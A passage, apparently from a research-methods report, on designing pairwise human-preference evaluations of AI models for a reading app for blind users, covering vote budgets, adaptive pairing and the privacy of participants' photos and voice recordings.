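Even with 500 votes per pair, a study can detect only preferences of about 56 to 44 or stronger, assuming the votes are independent. If each person casts ten votes and the correlation between them is 0.1, the smallest detectable preference is about 59 to 41.

Votes are still cheap compared with field use, so it makes sense to use them first to shorten a long list of models. If each of the 200 recruits spends six hours on the reading app study at $15 an hour, payments come to $18,000 for just two models.

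Adaptive pairing, as in HUMAINE, needs far fewer votes. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first model wins. That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 when one model wins 95% of the time, so a vote on the lopsided match gives about a fifth as much information.

The researchers could start with 20 votes on each of the 190 pairs, which takes 3,800 votes and gives a rough order. They would then collect 500 votes on each of the 19 pairs of neighbours in that order, bringing the total to 13,300 votes, or $3,325 instead of $23,750. The Bradley–Terry model combines the results into one ranking. The system that Petrova and colleagues used updates the order continually, so an early mistake doesn't permanently determine which pairs are compared.

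Another option is to show people four replies and have them pick the best and worst, which shows their preference in five of the six possible pairs. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) describes this as faster than voting on pairs. It would suit captions, but few people would want to hear the same letter read four times.

Choosing the prompts adaptively is riskier. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), picking prompts with either the least predictable winner or the most dissimilar answers did consistently worse than picking them at random. Random selection also keeps the mix of documents close to what people photograph.

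### Photos and voices

A photo of a letter can show a name, an address, a diagnosis and a bank balance. A voice recording identifies the speaker even if the words reveal nothing private. Yang and colleagues point out that voice data are biometric and that cloned voices make fraud easier. A leak could do lasting harm because participants can't change their voices as they would a password.

Gan and colleagues got consent before recording anyone in HUMANS and stored the recordings with restricted access. They will release the recordings only on request for research, and they plan to add noise first to make the voices harder to recognise. They also used software to remove personal details from written comments.

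Photos of documents are harder to protect because the private text is often what the model has to read. If the researchers blur an account number, they can't check whether the model read it correctly. It is safer to limit who sees the photos and for how long. Two trained checkers could work on a secure computer, save only the scores and delete the photos within a month. The company also needs the model providers to agree not to keep the photos or train on them.

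Blind participants may not know everything that is in their photos, such as a child's face or a neighbour's parcel, so consent at the start of the study doesn't cover those details well. The app should let people delete any entry by voice, and read out a warning when it detects a face or an address, although it will miss some. It should ask separately for permission to reuse photos after the study, and treat a missing answer as a refusal.

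For spoken questions, the company could keep a transcript and delete the audio the same day, unless it is studying speech recognition. Transcripts can also contain names. If the company wants to publish its data, the photos of made-up bills and empty medicine boxes are the best ones to start with, because the text on those items isn't anyone's personal information, though the photos may still show participants' surroundings.
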